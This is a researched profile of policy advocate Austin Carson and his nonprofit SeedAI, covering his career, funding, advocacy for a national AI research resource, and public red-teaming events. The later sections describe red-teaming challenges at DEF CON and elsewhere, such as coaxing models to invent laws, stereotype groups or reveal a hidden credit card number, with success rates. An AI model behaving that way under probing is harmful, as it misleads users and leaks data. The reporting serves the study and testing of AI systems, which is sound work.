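# Austin Carson's public statements on AI policy and safety

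## Who Austin Carson is and where he has stated his views

Austin Carson is an American technology-policy advocate who founded SeedAI, a Washington nonprofit that works to widen access to artificial intelligence and to inform policymakers about it. Before he started SeedAI in 2021, he worked in Congress, ran a think tank and set up the Washington government affairs office of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use to train their systems. He argues that the United States should spread computing power, data and AI education well beyond a handful of companies and universities, and that far more people should take part in testing AI. He has made much of this case in interviews and talks, so the record of his views depends partly on the quality of the transcripts.

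### From Congress to Nvidia

Carson studied journalism and started on Capitol Hill in communications. In the spring of 2022 he told Niki Christoff, host of the podcast Tech'ed Up, in the episode *No, Your Computer Isn't Listening to You*, that he had been the "token nerd" in every office he worked in. His first legislative director grew so tired of hearing about technology that Carson got the subject to himself. He spent about six and a half years in Congress and finished as legislative director to Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, running the legislative staff while working only on technology himself. According to *Austin Carson*, a biography from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, he also co-founded the Congressional Tech Staff Association and co-led two groups of members interested in technology, the Cybersecurity Caucus and the High Tech Caucus. Members of Congress chair caucuses, so he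 presumably led on the staff side.

Around 2016 he left to become executive director of TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank that the Stanford biography calls the Technology Freedom Institute. By then he was reading heavily about AI and wanted to start a project similar to what SeedAI became. A mentor suggested that he take the idea to Nvidia, which instead offered him a job, and he stayed there for three and a half years.

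Carson described that job in October 2022 in Quorum's *Building AI Across America*, a webinar on how to talk to policymakers about new technology. He put Nvidia's share of all AI training at between 80 and 90 per cent, and said the most useful thing such a company could do in Washington was to teach. Lobbying, by his own loose guess, had never taken up more than about 3 per cent of his work. He reasoned that if you find out early what congressional staff need, and deal with likely objections before anyone drafts a bill, there is not much left to lobby for. A sceptic could reply that this is simply good lobbying, and that a company pays for a government affairs office to serve its own interests. Carson brought the same method to SeedAI, which counts briefings for lawmakers among its main activities.

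### The University of Florida project

The idea for SeedAI came from a project Carson worked on in his last year or so at Nvidia. Chris Malachowsky, an Nvidia co-founder, wanted to give money to the University of Florida, where he had studied. He set out to turn the whole university towards AI instead of paying for a building. Carson put the gift at "70 or a hundred million dollars or something" and was unsure how much came from Malachowsky and how much from Nvidia. The state and the university then added a large investment.

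On Tech'ed Up, he described what the money bought. The university got a computer powerful enough for leading AI research. It already had a large body of health data, along with the privacy protections and legal agreements researchers need to use it. It hired researchers and teachers and wrote AI courses for use across the curriculum. It then worked with nearby institutions that had less research capacity, including historically black colleges and community colleges, to adapt the courses for their students. These parts depend on one another, since a college needs teachers to make good use of a computer and researchers need the right to use the data.

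The project struck Carson because Florida is not Silicon Valley. He told the Quorum audience that it had dispelled the common assumption that AI development will inevitably happen in some places and inevitably not in others. He had encountered negativity "approaching nihilism" about including a broader range of people and institutions. He wanted to use Florida as a template, break it into standard components, and let each community recombine them to suit its own strengths and worries. Together, the components make up the "seed" in the organisation's name. He said such a project was hard to run from inside a company because it was a "big tent enterprise" that needed balance, and he had to be free to work with both public and private partners.

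Florida was an unusually lucky place to start, though. It had a wealthy alumnus, a chipmaker with an interest in the outcome, a state government willing to add money, and a large store of health data. Carson described the project's design in 2022 but gave no figures for what the surrounding colleges had gained from it. His template is based on one well-funded example, and a town without a benefactor has to find the computer, the most expensive part, somewhere else. That is a large part of why he has worked so hard on federal funding for shared computing.

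### What SeedAI does

TheBridge's *Austin Carson*, a profile in a directory of technology and policy people, dates the launch of his AI nonprofit to October 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Carson (2025) recalled in *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government* that acquaintances in Washington thought the subject absurdly narrow and asked why he did not start a general technology nonprofit. He answered that AI was "the entire future of computing".

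The organisation's first programme, AI Across America, held forums with the Congressional AI Caucus in Palo Alto, Chicago, Houston and Washington. In his *Written Comments* to a 2023 Senate forum, Carson also listed a consortium of community colleges in Houston, Miami and Maricopa County, educational events for hundreds of lawmakers and policymakers, and a role in organising a public test of language models at the DEF CON hacker conference that August.

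SeedAI was still running *AI Across America* in 2026. The programme's website advertised a one-day meeting in Birmingham, Alabama, on 14 October, with the University of Alabama, Auburn University's Biggio Center and several local technology and development groups as partners. The agenda covered AI in Alabama's laboratories, state and city rules on AI, access to the state's computing infrastructure, and what communities get in return for hosting data centres. It listed Carson as moderator of the research panel. Four years earlier, in the Quorum webinar, he had named Alabama as one of the places that might get a shared AI site. The website also lists Atlanta, Baton Rouge, Nashville, Oxford and Salt Lake City. The agenda is evidence of what SeedAI tries to do and whom it can bring together, but not of whether any of these places ended up with more AI capacity.

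### Money and board

SeedAI began with three volunteers, no employees, and a launch event that took in $50,000. The tax returns in Civic Intelligence's *Seedai Inc* show that it has grown quickly since.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $87,380 | $14,717 | $72,663 |
| 2022 | $203,000 | $252,501 | $23,162 |
| 2023 | $1,486,325 | $1,881,027 | −$371,539 |
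| 2024 | $2,586,716 | $2,338,182 | −$123,005 |

SeedAI overspent heavily in 2023 and covered the gap with loans from its officers, directors or senior staff. It still owed them $411,669 at the end of 2024, according to its 2024 return on Civic Intelligence. It had seven employees that year and paid Carson $190,000. Asked whether it had engaged in lobbying, it answered "no", the same answer it gave in 2021.

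The public copies of the returns omit donors' names, but one large funder, Open Philanthropy, has published its grants. It has a programme on what it calls potential risks from advanced AI. Its *SeedAI — General Support* (2025) records a grant of $1,610,178 in March 2025, equal to about 62 per cent of what SeedAI took in the year before. The grant covers general costs, including policy work on testing and evaluating AI and on speeding up technologies that reduce risk. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists another, undated grant of $1.5 million for senior operations staff, events and a "policy shop" to answer requests from policymakers.

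Open Philanthropy made both grants under its risk programme, which is a little at odds with how SeedAI publicly describes itself. SeedAI's first tax return gave its purpose as creating AI resources and a more diverse workforce, and by 2024 its mission had become "broad participation in AI development and governance". Carson has talked about risk since at least 2022, so the money may not have changed his mind, but a reader who knows SeedAI only as an access organisation would not know what its largest known funder is paying for. The returns don't show whether any AI company also gives money. Carson wrote in his Senate comments that SeedAI had "partnered with a variety of leading AI companies", which could mean money, staff time or access to models.

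The board has a direct link to one such company, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. On Tech'ed Up, Carson called himself a "horrible fanboy" of Anthropic. He recommended the newsletter of its co-founder Jack Clark and a talk Clark had given at SeedAI's opening event, "Why is AI so crazy right now?" That October he told the Quorum audience that a board member, unnamed in the transcript, wrote the best AI newsletter and had given a talk with the same title. SeedAI's tax returns for 2021, 2022 and 2024 list a Jack Clark as secretary and do not mention an employer. The talk shows that this board member is the Anthropic co-founder. Clark's own biography, *About*, confirms that he co-founded Anthropic and writes the newsletter Import AI, but does not list SeedAI among his affiliations.

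Clark was one of three founding directors and one of six voting members in 2024, and SeedAI did not pay him. It is unclear how much time he gave. Intellispect's copy of the 2022 return lists him at 15 hours a week and Carson, who ran the organisation, at one, which looks like an error in the form. The link is relevant to Carson's statements on how government should test AI models, because Anthropic sells such models, but no source traces any of Carson's positions to Clark.

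Shane Tews, the treasurer, is a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. According to Constituting America's *Shane Tews*, she also chairs the board of TechFreedom, Carson's former employer. The other directors in 2024 were Kellee Wicker, Tiffany Moore and Tyrance Billingsley.

### The record of his statements

The Tech'ed Up interview is the earliest long text. Carson and Christoff mention a South by Southwest appearance "a couple of weeks ago", and Christoff says SeedAI started the previous autumn, so they spoke in late March or April 2022. The transcript is detailed enough to include interruptions. Christoff wanted a primer, so Carson explained how a model learns from data, why bias in data mostly reflects bias in society, and why phones are probably not eavesdropping on their owners. He also complained that people spend too little energy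 on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's behaviour fit human intentions and interests. The interview is good evidence of his starting assumptions but weaker on policy, which came up only in the last few minutes.

Quorum published its webinar on 11 October 2022. Of the four statements available in full, it reveals the most about how Carson works, because he was advising people who wanted to influence Congress. He sorted congressional staff into enthusiasts, people who are curious but short of time, and people who will listen only if it benefits their boss, their district or their own career. He also proposed testbeds, which are shared environments where people can try and study AI systems in realistic settings. Seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, he told the audience that "we are before the crazy part still". Software produced the transcript and made errors such as "C ai" for SeedAI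 and "a video" for Nvidia, so the gist is reliable but the exact wording of difficult sentences may not be. Carson also played promotional videos during the session, and their scripted lines should be attributed to SeedAI and its guests.

Carson's most deliberate statement is his written comments to the Senate from 2023. That year Senate leaders held nine AI Insight Forums, where invited experts debated one another while senators moderated. Senator Schumer's office described the forums as a complement to committee hearings. Carson spoke at the second, on innovation. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from the same office, lists him alongside the investor Marc Andreessen, Derrick Johnson of the NAACP and Stella Biderman of the open-source research group EleutherAI. In his comments, after describing SeedAI's programmes, Carson recommended working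 directly with communities, building open, affordable platforms that introduce more people to AI, and fully funding the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a proposed shared infrastructure that would give researchers and students computing power, data and tools. He also discussed red teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for faults so that its makers can fix them, and open weights, model parameters that a developer releases for anyone to download, run and modify. Carson signed the comments but introduced them as SeedAI's views and moved between "I" and "SeedAI" throughout, so only the positions he stated as "I" are plainly his own rather than the organisation's.

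The fourth text is a short talk that FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, published in February 2025. Carson described spending years trying to get a provision into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Members attach many narrow provisions to it because Congress almost always passes it. Carson had expected fifteen minutes but had only five, so he hurried and apologised for not reaching the most important part. The transcript is clean and the account is first-hand, but it relies on one participant's memory of events going back to 2017. FAR.AI's summary above the transcript is tidier than the talk, so Carson's own words are the better guide.

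Other appearances are known mainly from the hosts' promotional blurbs, which are reasonable evidence of where Carson spoke and on what subject, but poor evidence of what he thinks. The Dynamist's *AI for Science and Discovery, w/Austin Carson* introduces a 54-minute conversation from May 2025 on AI in scientific research. The show notes warn of a technological race, in the host's words rather than Carson's, and credit him with having "organized the first-ever generative AI red-teaming event at DEF CON". In his Senate comments he claimed only to have co-organised it. The blurb for SC Media's *Testing AI Before It Comes To Get You*, an undated security podcast, says he spends most of his time "thinking about ways to abuse LLMs", which is hard to reconcile with his work on community college partnerships and briefings for congressional staff. DEF CON's *Hack the Future* is the abstract of a 2023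 panel on red teaming that he shared with Arati Prabhakar, then President Biden's science adviser. The summary of *Advancing AI Readiness with SeedAI's Austin Carson and Joshua New*, an undated episode from the Washington think tank CSIS, is little more than a list of topics, including the opportunities and risks of using AI in science.

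## American competitiveness and wider access to AI

Carson argues that the United States has a better chance of staying ahead in AI if many more people, in more parts of the country, can work on it. In his 2023 comments to the Senate, he began by observing that AI talent is concentrated in a handful of companies, most of them in Silicon Valley. Many able researchers and entrepreneurs elsewhere lack the basic infrastructure to develop and test an idea. He feared that AI would therefore make a small group rich, as he thought earlier technologies had. He also thought a small group would leave a lot of useful work undone, since AI can solve local problems only if the people who know those problems help to develop it. Spreading computing power, data and training would address both worries by letting more people share in the gains and giving the country a larger and more varied workforce with which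 to keep its lead.

The last step needs the most support. Wider access leads fairly directly to a fairer outcome, but it leads to national leadership only if a shortage of computing or training is holding back people who would otherwise do valuable work. Carson gave the senators no estimate of how many such people there are. A year earlier, in the Quorum webinar, he said his work had taught him that he had never considered perhaps 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the things that worried other people about AI. That figure is a guess about worries rather than inventions, but it suggests that a narrow group of developers will overlook things.

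### Testbeds in many districts

In the same webinar, Carson said he would spread resources around by using testbeds for both research and product development. Researchers at a testbed could study a large language model alongside people from companies, government, standards bodies and advocacy groups. Local firms and colleges could then use the same computers, and much of the same data and staff, to build products. He also liked this combination for political reasons, because doing both safety research and commercial work would give each camp a reason to support a site that would otherwise look like one camp's project.

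The plan would also reduce the funding that the NAIRR had to request. The NAIRR needed a great deal of shared computing, and Carson expected a request for billions of dollars to be as contentious as JEDI, a cloud-computing contract that the Pentagon cancelled in 2021 after a long court fight over its award to Microsoft. He proposed building testbeds around the country with money from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories and supports research. The testbeds would be linked together and supply most of the computing, so the NAIRR's central piece would be much less expensive.

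Each site would also give a member of Congress something to show voters at home. Carson thought the links between sites would make the network valuable, but that it would fail in its purpose without "some substantial tie to everybody". He acknowledged that people he respected disagreed. One technical objection is that the largest AI computing jobs need thousands of chips working closely together, so ten modest computers in ten districts are a poor substitute for one big one. The plan suits research and teaching that can run on smaller machines, which covers a lot of what colleges want to do.

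Carson used AI Across America to look for partners and projects for such sites. The opening event at Stanford brought officials, companies, startups and students together to discuss the NAIRR and a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of US university research. At the next event, on the South Side of Chicago, he wanted to learn what local people had experienced, which efforts were already working, and what well-meaning outsiders had got wrong.

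Shell had a project on predictive maintenance, which uses equipment data to forecast when a part will fail so that engineers can replace it in time. Students at a community college were doing the same work. Carson, who hoped to find matches like this, said they "should just pair together". Shell would presumably bring the machines and the records of past breakdowns, which students rarely see. The students would be possible recruits who already knew the technique, and the local member of Congress could talk about jobs. A testbed could add computing power, a secure place for Shell's data, and researchers to check whether the forecasts held up on real equipment.

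Carson didn't name the college or report that the two sides ever met, so the example illustrates the plan but doesn't show that it works. It also leaves awkward questions open, such as who would own what the students built. He did have a rule on wages, "everybody should get paid", which he adopted because some programmes had outsourced work without paying for it.

### The $2.6 billion request

In his 2023 Senate comments, Carson backed full funding for the NAIRR as designed by a federal task force, at $2.6 billion over an initial six years. He thought the real need was probably higher, because generative AI was developing quickly and private investment in AI was growing. The task force had unanimously recommended a federated system, in which many organisations contribute computers, datasets, testbeds and support staff, and users reach all of them through one portal. SeedAI hosted the launch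 of the task force's report.

He wanted Congress to provide the whole sum upfront, outside the normal appropriations process, as it had done for semiconductors in the CHIPS and Science Act. Congress usually sets agencies' budgets a year at a time, and a programme can get far less than its planners expected. This is a particular problem for shared computing, which depends on long contracts and specialists who can easily find work elsewhere.

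Carson also told the senators that a fully working NAIRR would probably match the CHIPS Act's economic and national security benefits "dollar for dollar". This compares the return on each dollar, so a $2.6 billion NAIRR would not have to do as much good as the whole chip programme. The claim may be true, but Carson presented it as SeedAI's belief and cited no study or estimate. Nobody could yet have measured the CHIPS Act's benefits, because the Act was little more than a year old and the factories it subsidised were years from full production.

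Carson didn't want to wait for Congress before starting. SeedAI was in early talks about a lab that would demonstrate a small version of the federated system. He also urged agencies, companies and charities to sponsor "grand challenges" that would begin the NAIRR's research early.

### What he means by winning

In 2023 Carson wrote repeatedly about people whom earlier waves of technology had left out, but his emphasis has since shifted to competitiveness. In April 2026 four senators reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR in law, and Senator Todd Young's press release, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), included Carson's endorsement. He called computing, data and tools "major bottlenecks for AI" and urged Congress to remove them for students, scientists, startups and established businesses. The policy is much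 the same, and the new emphasis fits his 2022 advice to start from what the listener wants. His argument in the press release is only two sentences long, so it isn't enough to show whether his own priorities have changed too.

Carson has also talked about what winning the AI race would mean, although the record is thin. He gave an undated interview, titled *Winning the AI Race Doesn't Mean Beating China*, to Horizons, a series from the data centre builder Compass Datacenters. According to the company's summary, he argues that lasting leadership comes from AI that improves people's lives and from drawing on talent across the whole country, and that outpacing an adversary is the wrong goal. Another heading on the same page, "Whoever Wins the AI Race Will Control the Future", seems to conflict with that argument.

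Very few of the words there are Carson's own. The company quotes him as saying that even the most advanced AI will "unquestionably fail", but its writer adds the condition that this happens when nobody has grounded it in real needs. In the one full quotation, he calls for "a new era of discovery" and says the brilliance of the American people will allow the country "to win internationally", so he does want the United States to win. The idea that winning doesn't mean beating China fits his other statements, but that wording may be the company's.

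His case for AI in science is less clear, because the hosts' descriptions of his May 2025 podcast and his CSIS interview leave out his answers. The podcast's host introduced the subject with the American Science Acceleration Project, a bipartisan plan in Congress to make American research ten times faster by 2030, but that doesn't show that Carson endorses the target. His other statements suggest that he would want scientists outside the best-known universities to have the tools too. Even with better access, some delays would remain, because AI can shorten the search for a promising drug but not the time patients take to respond in a clinical trial.

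### Frontier models and chips

Another common view in Washington is that the contest with China depends on who trains the most powerful models and who controls the best chips. If those models can do research, write software and find security weaknesses, even a short lead could bring large military and economic advantages. On this view, the government should concentrate on chip exports, electricity and very large data centres, and the NAIRR matters little. Carson's request of about $430 million a year is small next to what a single leading AI company spends on computing. SeedAI conceded part of this argument in a promotional video that Carson played in 2022, in which the narrator warned that AI was becoming so costly that public investment couldn't keep up.

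Carson's best argument for wider access is that a country benefits from a technology by using it. In 2022 he complained that companies were commercialising language models very quickly but the benefits were not spreading as broadly as they could, even though people could use the models without writing code. A country's lead in developing models is worth less if most of its firms, hospitals and schools don't know how to use them.

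That is a good argument for training and local support, but a weaker one for the NAIRR, whose main users are researchers. SeedAI's workshop in Washington in January 2026 produced some evidence on this point. It brought together about 100 people from government, business, universities and charities, with funding from NSF and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. Carson was one of five organisers. SeedAI's *AI-Ready America* sets out findings and recommendations from the participants' discussions, so they are not simply Carson's views.

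The participants thought the main obstacle to wide adoption was a lack of support for the people others turn to for help, such as teachers, nurses and small-business advisers. They wanted to fund networks that communities already trust, such as the Cooperative Extension System, which has had a presence in nearly every American county for more than a century. They also preferred projects that start with a local problem. For example, before New Mexico State University introduced any AI, it worked with cattle farmers and identified a need to track their animals.

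The workshop also recommended more computing, through regional "compute commons" that would use federal seed money to attract state and local funds. But the participants said that trained people are scarcer than machines. SeedAI chose the participants and wrote up the results. The evidence is mostly practitioners' experience and doesn't include a comparison between places that tried different approaches.

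Timing is a more serious difficulty for Carson. Building a workforce takes years, and the most important period of AI development could be over before the students arrive. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who sat on SeedAI's board in 2024, predicted faster progress in the coming years. His prediction appeared in an item in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) on Anthropic's warning that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human involvement. If Clark is right, wider access will still affect who benefits, but it will have less effect on which country leads. The government can pursue both aims at once, since restricting chip exports takes nothing away from the NAIRR. The conflict between them is mainly over money and lawmakers' attention.

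### Who would control the shared computers

In the Quorum webinar, Carson also recalled "a pretty significant blowback" to the NAIRR from people who might have been expected to like it. The White House had just published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from harmful AI. Some critics, whom Carson did not name, thought the NAIRR was incompatible with the blueprint because a large company would inevitably capture the resource or because it would support the wrong kinds of research.

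A national resource could be captured because a few companies own most of the computing it would need. If the government rents that computing or accepts it as a gift, researchers learn those companies' tools and build their projects around them, and the public ends up paying to strengthen the firms whose power it hoped to reduce.

Carson replied only indirectly. He said he agreed with most of the Blueprint's broad principles, but that an AI system's safety depends on where and how people use it, so the country needs a shared place to test systems in context. This explains why he wanted a NAIRR, but not who would control it. Elsewhere in the talk he welcomed companies that came with a good plan and weren't trying to take over the project, but he didn't explain who would stop a company that tried. His proposal for many local sites might have made it harder for one supplier to dominate, though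 he didn't offer it as an answer to these critics.

Companies have since become central to the NAIRR. NSF began a pilot in 2024 and counts more than 25 private-sector partners. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*, lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Carson's former employer, Nvidia, among them. Technology trade groups including TechNet and the Business Software Alliance support the Senate bill. The pilot depends on companies, but nothing in these sources suggests that a company has decided which research goes ahead.

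The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) would give the public some protection by having NSF run the NAIRR, publish a yearly report, encourage open-source software and hold an open competition before handing any operations to an outside body. But the bill does not limit how much of the NAIRR companies may donate or set rules on conflicts of interest. It would also exempt the NAIRR's advisory committee from the law that normally makes such committees meet in public. Participants in SeedAI's 2026 workshop described how donors can use their position, citing technology companies that offered institutions equipment on condition that the recipients did not work with competitors.

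### Where the NAIRR stands

The NAIRR now exists, but without the legal basis or funding Carson asked for. The pilot followed an executive order from President Biden, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the pilot continued. Committees in both chambers approved an earlier CREATE AI Act between July and September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but Congress never passed it.

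House members introduced a new version of the CREATE AI Act in March 2025. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists SeedAI as one of three endorsers. The committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June 2026, and LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) listed no later action as of early September. The Senate version had not moved beyond its introduction by June, according to AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026).

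Even if the Senate bill passed as written, it would give Carson only part of what he wanted. It includes testbeds among the NAIRR's resources but authorises no money. It would let NSF charge fees, as long as some access stayed free. Students and researchers at colleges and nonprofits could apply, as could those at small businesses that have received federal funding. Other companies would need special approval from NSF and the White House science office, which means that many of the startups and established businesses in Carson's endorsement would have no automatic right to use the NAIRR.

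Meanwhile, NSF has begun to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that in September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre. The centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing and data, build a single national portal and help people use it. The award does not pay for research or for buying infrastructure, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of NSF's call for proposals. Bruch says the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in two and a half years. That is good evidence of demand well beyond Silicon Valley, but it doesn't show how the computing was divided between rich and poor universities or what the research produced.

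A month earlier NSF had announced a $100 million programme of state and regional AI hubs, which looks a lot like Carson's 2022 plan. NSF will support up to ten hubs at first, with no more than one for each state or region, and encourages them to connect to the NAIRR. But Carson wanted federal programmes to build the local sites, while under NSF's scheme states, universities, companies and charities supply the computing and NSF pays for coordination and training. A region without wealthy partners could struggle to put a bid together, just as a town without a benefactor would struggle to copy Florida. NSF presents the hubs as a response to a White House report on science, and no source credits Carson with the idea.

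The two NSF commitments total $135 million, about 5 per cent of the $2.6 billion that Carson requested, not counting donated computing and related NSF programmes. NSF also faces possible budget cuts. According to FABBS's *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), the agency last received $8.75 billion, the White House asked for about $4 billion for 2027, and a House subcommittee recommended $7 billion. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the administration made this pledge in July even though overall federal research funding was due to fall. Some of that money could reach the NAIRR, but its managers will still have to compete for funds every year, which Carson's proposed upfront payment would have avoided.

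## Letting the public test AI models

Carson's argument for public testing starts with the huge amounts of human writing that language models learn from. In the 2022 Tech'ed Up interview, he said that bias in data was "more about bias in society" than about whoever wrote the code, and that the data contained every structural inequality, along with people's goodness and badness. He also said that models became more racist as they grew, and wondered whether they were giving the majority more and more weight.

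Carson thought developers still mattered because they have to foresee who might be harmed. He thought a fairly uniform group, in which he included himself and his host, might not know about harms to other communities. Niki Christoff gave the example of LinkedIn repeatedly showing her career advice for women, which she hadn't asked for and found rather offensive. Carson replied that unless people like her helped build such systems, complaints like hers would probably stay in "the requests pile".

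He added the point about context in the Quorum webinar that October. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, had been holding public sessions on managing AI risk. Carson said the overwhelming message from a panel on testing was "context, context, context", meaning that where and how people use a system matters most. He thought existing law could handle obvious cases such as housing discrimination. For less obvious harms, he wanted a wide range of people to take part in testing, because others had raised many concerns he had never considered. He also acknowledged that, as a white man, he was unlikely to be sent to prison or refused a loan because of an AI system.

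The same panel alarmed Carson. He said one expert told the group they would never agree to test or validate a large language model, because nobody could know what was going on inside it. Others agreed, and one thought any model would be obsolete by the time they finished testing it. Carson was astonished that the discussion then moved on, because companies were already selling this "insanely powerful technology" and people who tested systems for a living had just said they didn't know how to check it.

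The experts had a point. Validating a system means showing that it is fit for a particular use, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for even thousands of volunteers to check. Volunteers may still find faults that a small team would miss. A company could also find more faults by hiring testers from many backgrounds or studying users' complaints, but it would then choose the testers and decide what to publish. Public testing gives outsiders some evidence of their own, which may be a better reason for it than the one Carson stressed.

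### The Generative Red Team Challenge

SeedAI first ran two pilots for students, with Houston Community College in March 2023 and at Howard University that June. Its grassroots programme manager, Denzel Wilson, described them to a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Denzel Wilson* (2024). SeedAI then organised the full event, the Generative Red Team Challenge, at DEF CON in Las Vegas that August with AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems. In *Growing the Community of AI Hackers with the Generative Red Team*, the abstract of a conference talk, Carson and the founders of those two groups, Sven Cattell and Rumman Chowdhury, wrote that they wanted more people to know how to evaluate language models.

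Eight developers supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 challenges as they could. In each, they tried to make a model fail in a particular way, such as getting a sum wrong, inventing a US law, stereotyping a group of people or revealing a hidden credit card number. When they thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading. The organisers tied the challenges to the principles of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

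Over two and a half days, 2,244 people exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations, according to the organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They submitted 6,384 of those conversations, and 2,702 counted as successes, about 42 per cent of submissions and 15 per cent of all conversations.

Carson told NPR, in Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots*, that people from different backgrounds have different linguistic styles and somewhat different ways of thinking. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states to bring in such people, and the students made up about a tenth of the participants. Most of the others presumably came for DEF CON anyway, and people who attend a hacker conference aren't representative of the public. The organisers' slides of initial data,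 *Generative Red Team Challenge*, don't break down the results by participants' backgrounds, so they can't be used to test the part of Carson's argument that most needed testing, that different people find different faults.

The design also limited what participants could discover. The organisers had agreed on the 21 kinds of failure beforehand with the companies, the White House and civil society groups, but Carson was worried about harms that such a group would overlook. Participants also didn't spend most of their time on the social harms he had in mind. The credit card challenge drew 2,350 conversations, while those on stereotypes, the worth of different groups and overcorrection for minorities drew a combined 1,684.

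### What the results showed

Humane Intelligence published the main analysis in April 2024. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces its summary and lists five authors, including Cattell and Chowdhury but not Carson. The authors also included staff from Google and Cohere, two of the companies whose models were tested. The authors said they had worked independently, but they showed the report to all their partners before publishing it.

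ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses* gives success rates for several challenges. These rates are listed here alongside the number of conversations given in the organisers' slides.

| What participants tried to get from the model | Conversations | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematical error | 1,668 | 76% |
| An invented place | 1,069 | 61% |
| False legal information | 435 | 45% |
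| Overcorrection for a minority group | 191 | 40% |
| A claim that one group is worth less than another | 773 | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The models were much more likely to be wrong than to be openly hateful. Carson's 2022 remark about racism in larger models could still be true, because developers can train a model to avoid the worst statements while subtler bias remains. But the result suggests that a contest built around blatant failures is a poor way to find subtler bias.

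Participants were trying to cause failures and submitted only the attempts they thought had worked, so these rates don't estimate how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. The data didn't identify which company's model produced each answer. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra layers of protection, so the averages don't describe any model that people used. All eight models are also long out of date.

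The most useful finding was that models tended to accept a false claim in a question and build on it, so users could mislead them without meaning to. When one participant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, the chatbot wrote about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Chowdhury concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs. This supports Carson, because professionals looking for clever attacks could easily overlook an honest mistake. But finding this problem may not have required a varied group of testers, since anyone can start from a false belief.

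The companies said they would use the data to make their systems safer, but the published summaries don't identify any fixes they made. Researchers did get a large public set of conversations. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this set became the basis of a 2024 programme that offered bounties for finding faults.

### Local events, a platform and a committee

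In October 2023 SeedAI announced Hack the Future, a series of local events where people would test AI models and receive training. It chose to begin in Greenwood, the historic Black business district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, where the local group Black Tech Street and other community advisers would select the challenges. People who might be harmed would therefore help decide what to look for, which would correct one weakness of the DEF CON contest. Carson also promised that each community organisation would own the data it generated.

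SeedAI held the events, though it had to move the first from October to the following February, according to The Black Wall Street Times (2024). By September 2024, Wilson counted nine events, in places including Greenwood, Cleveland and Atlanta, which had reached more than 250 students. It isn't clear whether that total includes the students SeedAI took to DEF CON. The work in Greenwood has also led to a longer partnership. Expansion Solutions Magazine's *New Technology Hub in Historic Greenwood District* describes an AI centre that Black Tech Street runs there with Microsoft and SeedAI. Backed by $10.6 million of federal money, the centre provides training and helps local organisations adopt AI.

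Carson also told the Senate in 2023 that he wanted an open-source testing platform. It would centre on open-source models and run on any company's cloud, so that colleges and communities could add their own exercises. SeedAI introduced a platform in Houston in October 2024, at an event for just over 80 people. AE Studio, which developed it, says in *Behind the scenes at Hack the Future* (2024) that testing a model on it is as simple as texting. Participants found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, but AE Studio doesn't report whether anyone fixed them. AE Studio also doesn't describe the platform as open source, and SeedAI does not appear to have released the code.

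Carson hoped that testing across the country would lead to public leaderboards that ranked models by how safe people found them and how well they matched people's values. Open-source developers would then compete to improve their scores. SeedAI doesn't seem to have built such a leaderboard, and it would be hard to do well because Americans disagree about values. A single ranking could hide the differences that Carson wanted to capture.

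Others have since run public tests on the scale he imagined. Gray Swan (2025), an AI security company, held a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Participants competed for prize money by trying to elicit 44 listed harmful behaviours from 22 models. They made 1.8 million attempts, of which about 62,000 succeeded. Because the list was set for them, the contest measured the models' resistance to determined attackers but didn't show what worried the public.

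His most ambitious idea was a "National AI Advisory Committee 2.0" that would bring together independent auditors' findings, companies' disclosures and the government's own investigations. He expected the auditors to do much of the work of understanding advanced AI. A broad group of community members would help guide research and regulation, so that rules would be based on evidence and practical to follow. The committee would address a real problem, because a fault found in Houston is of little use if no developer or regulator hears of it. But Carson didn't say who would appoint the committee or whether anyone would have to act on its advice. Wilson's requests to Congress a year later did not include the committee.

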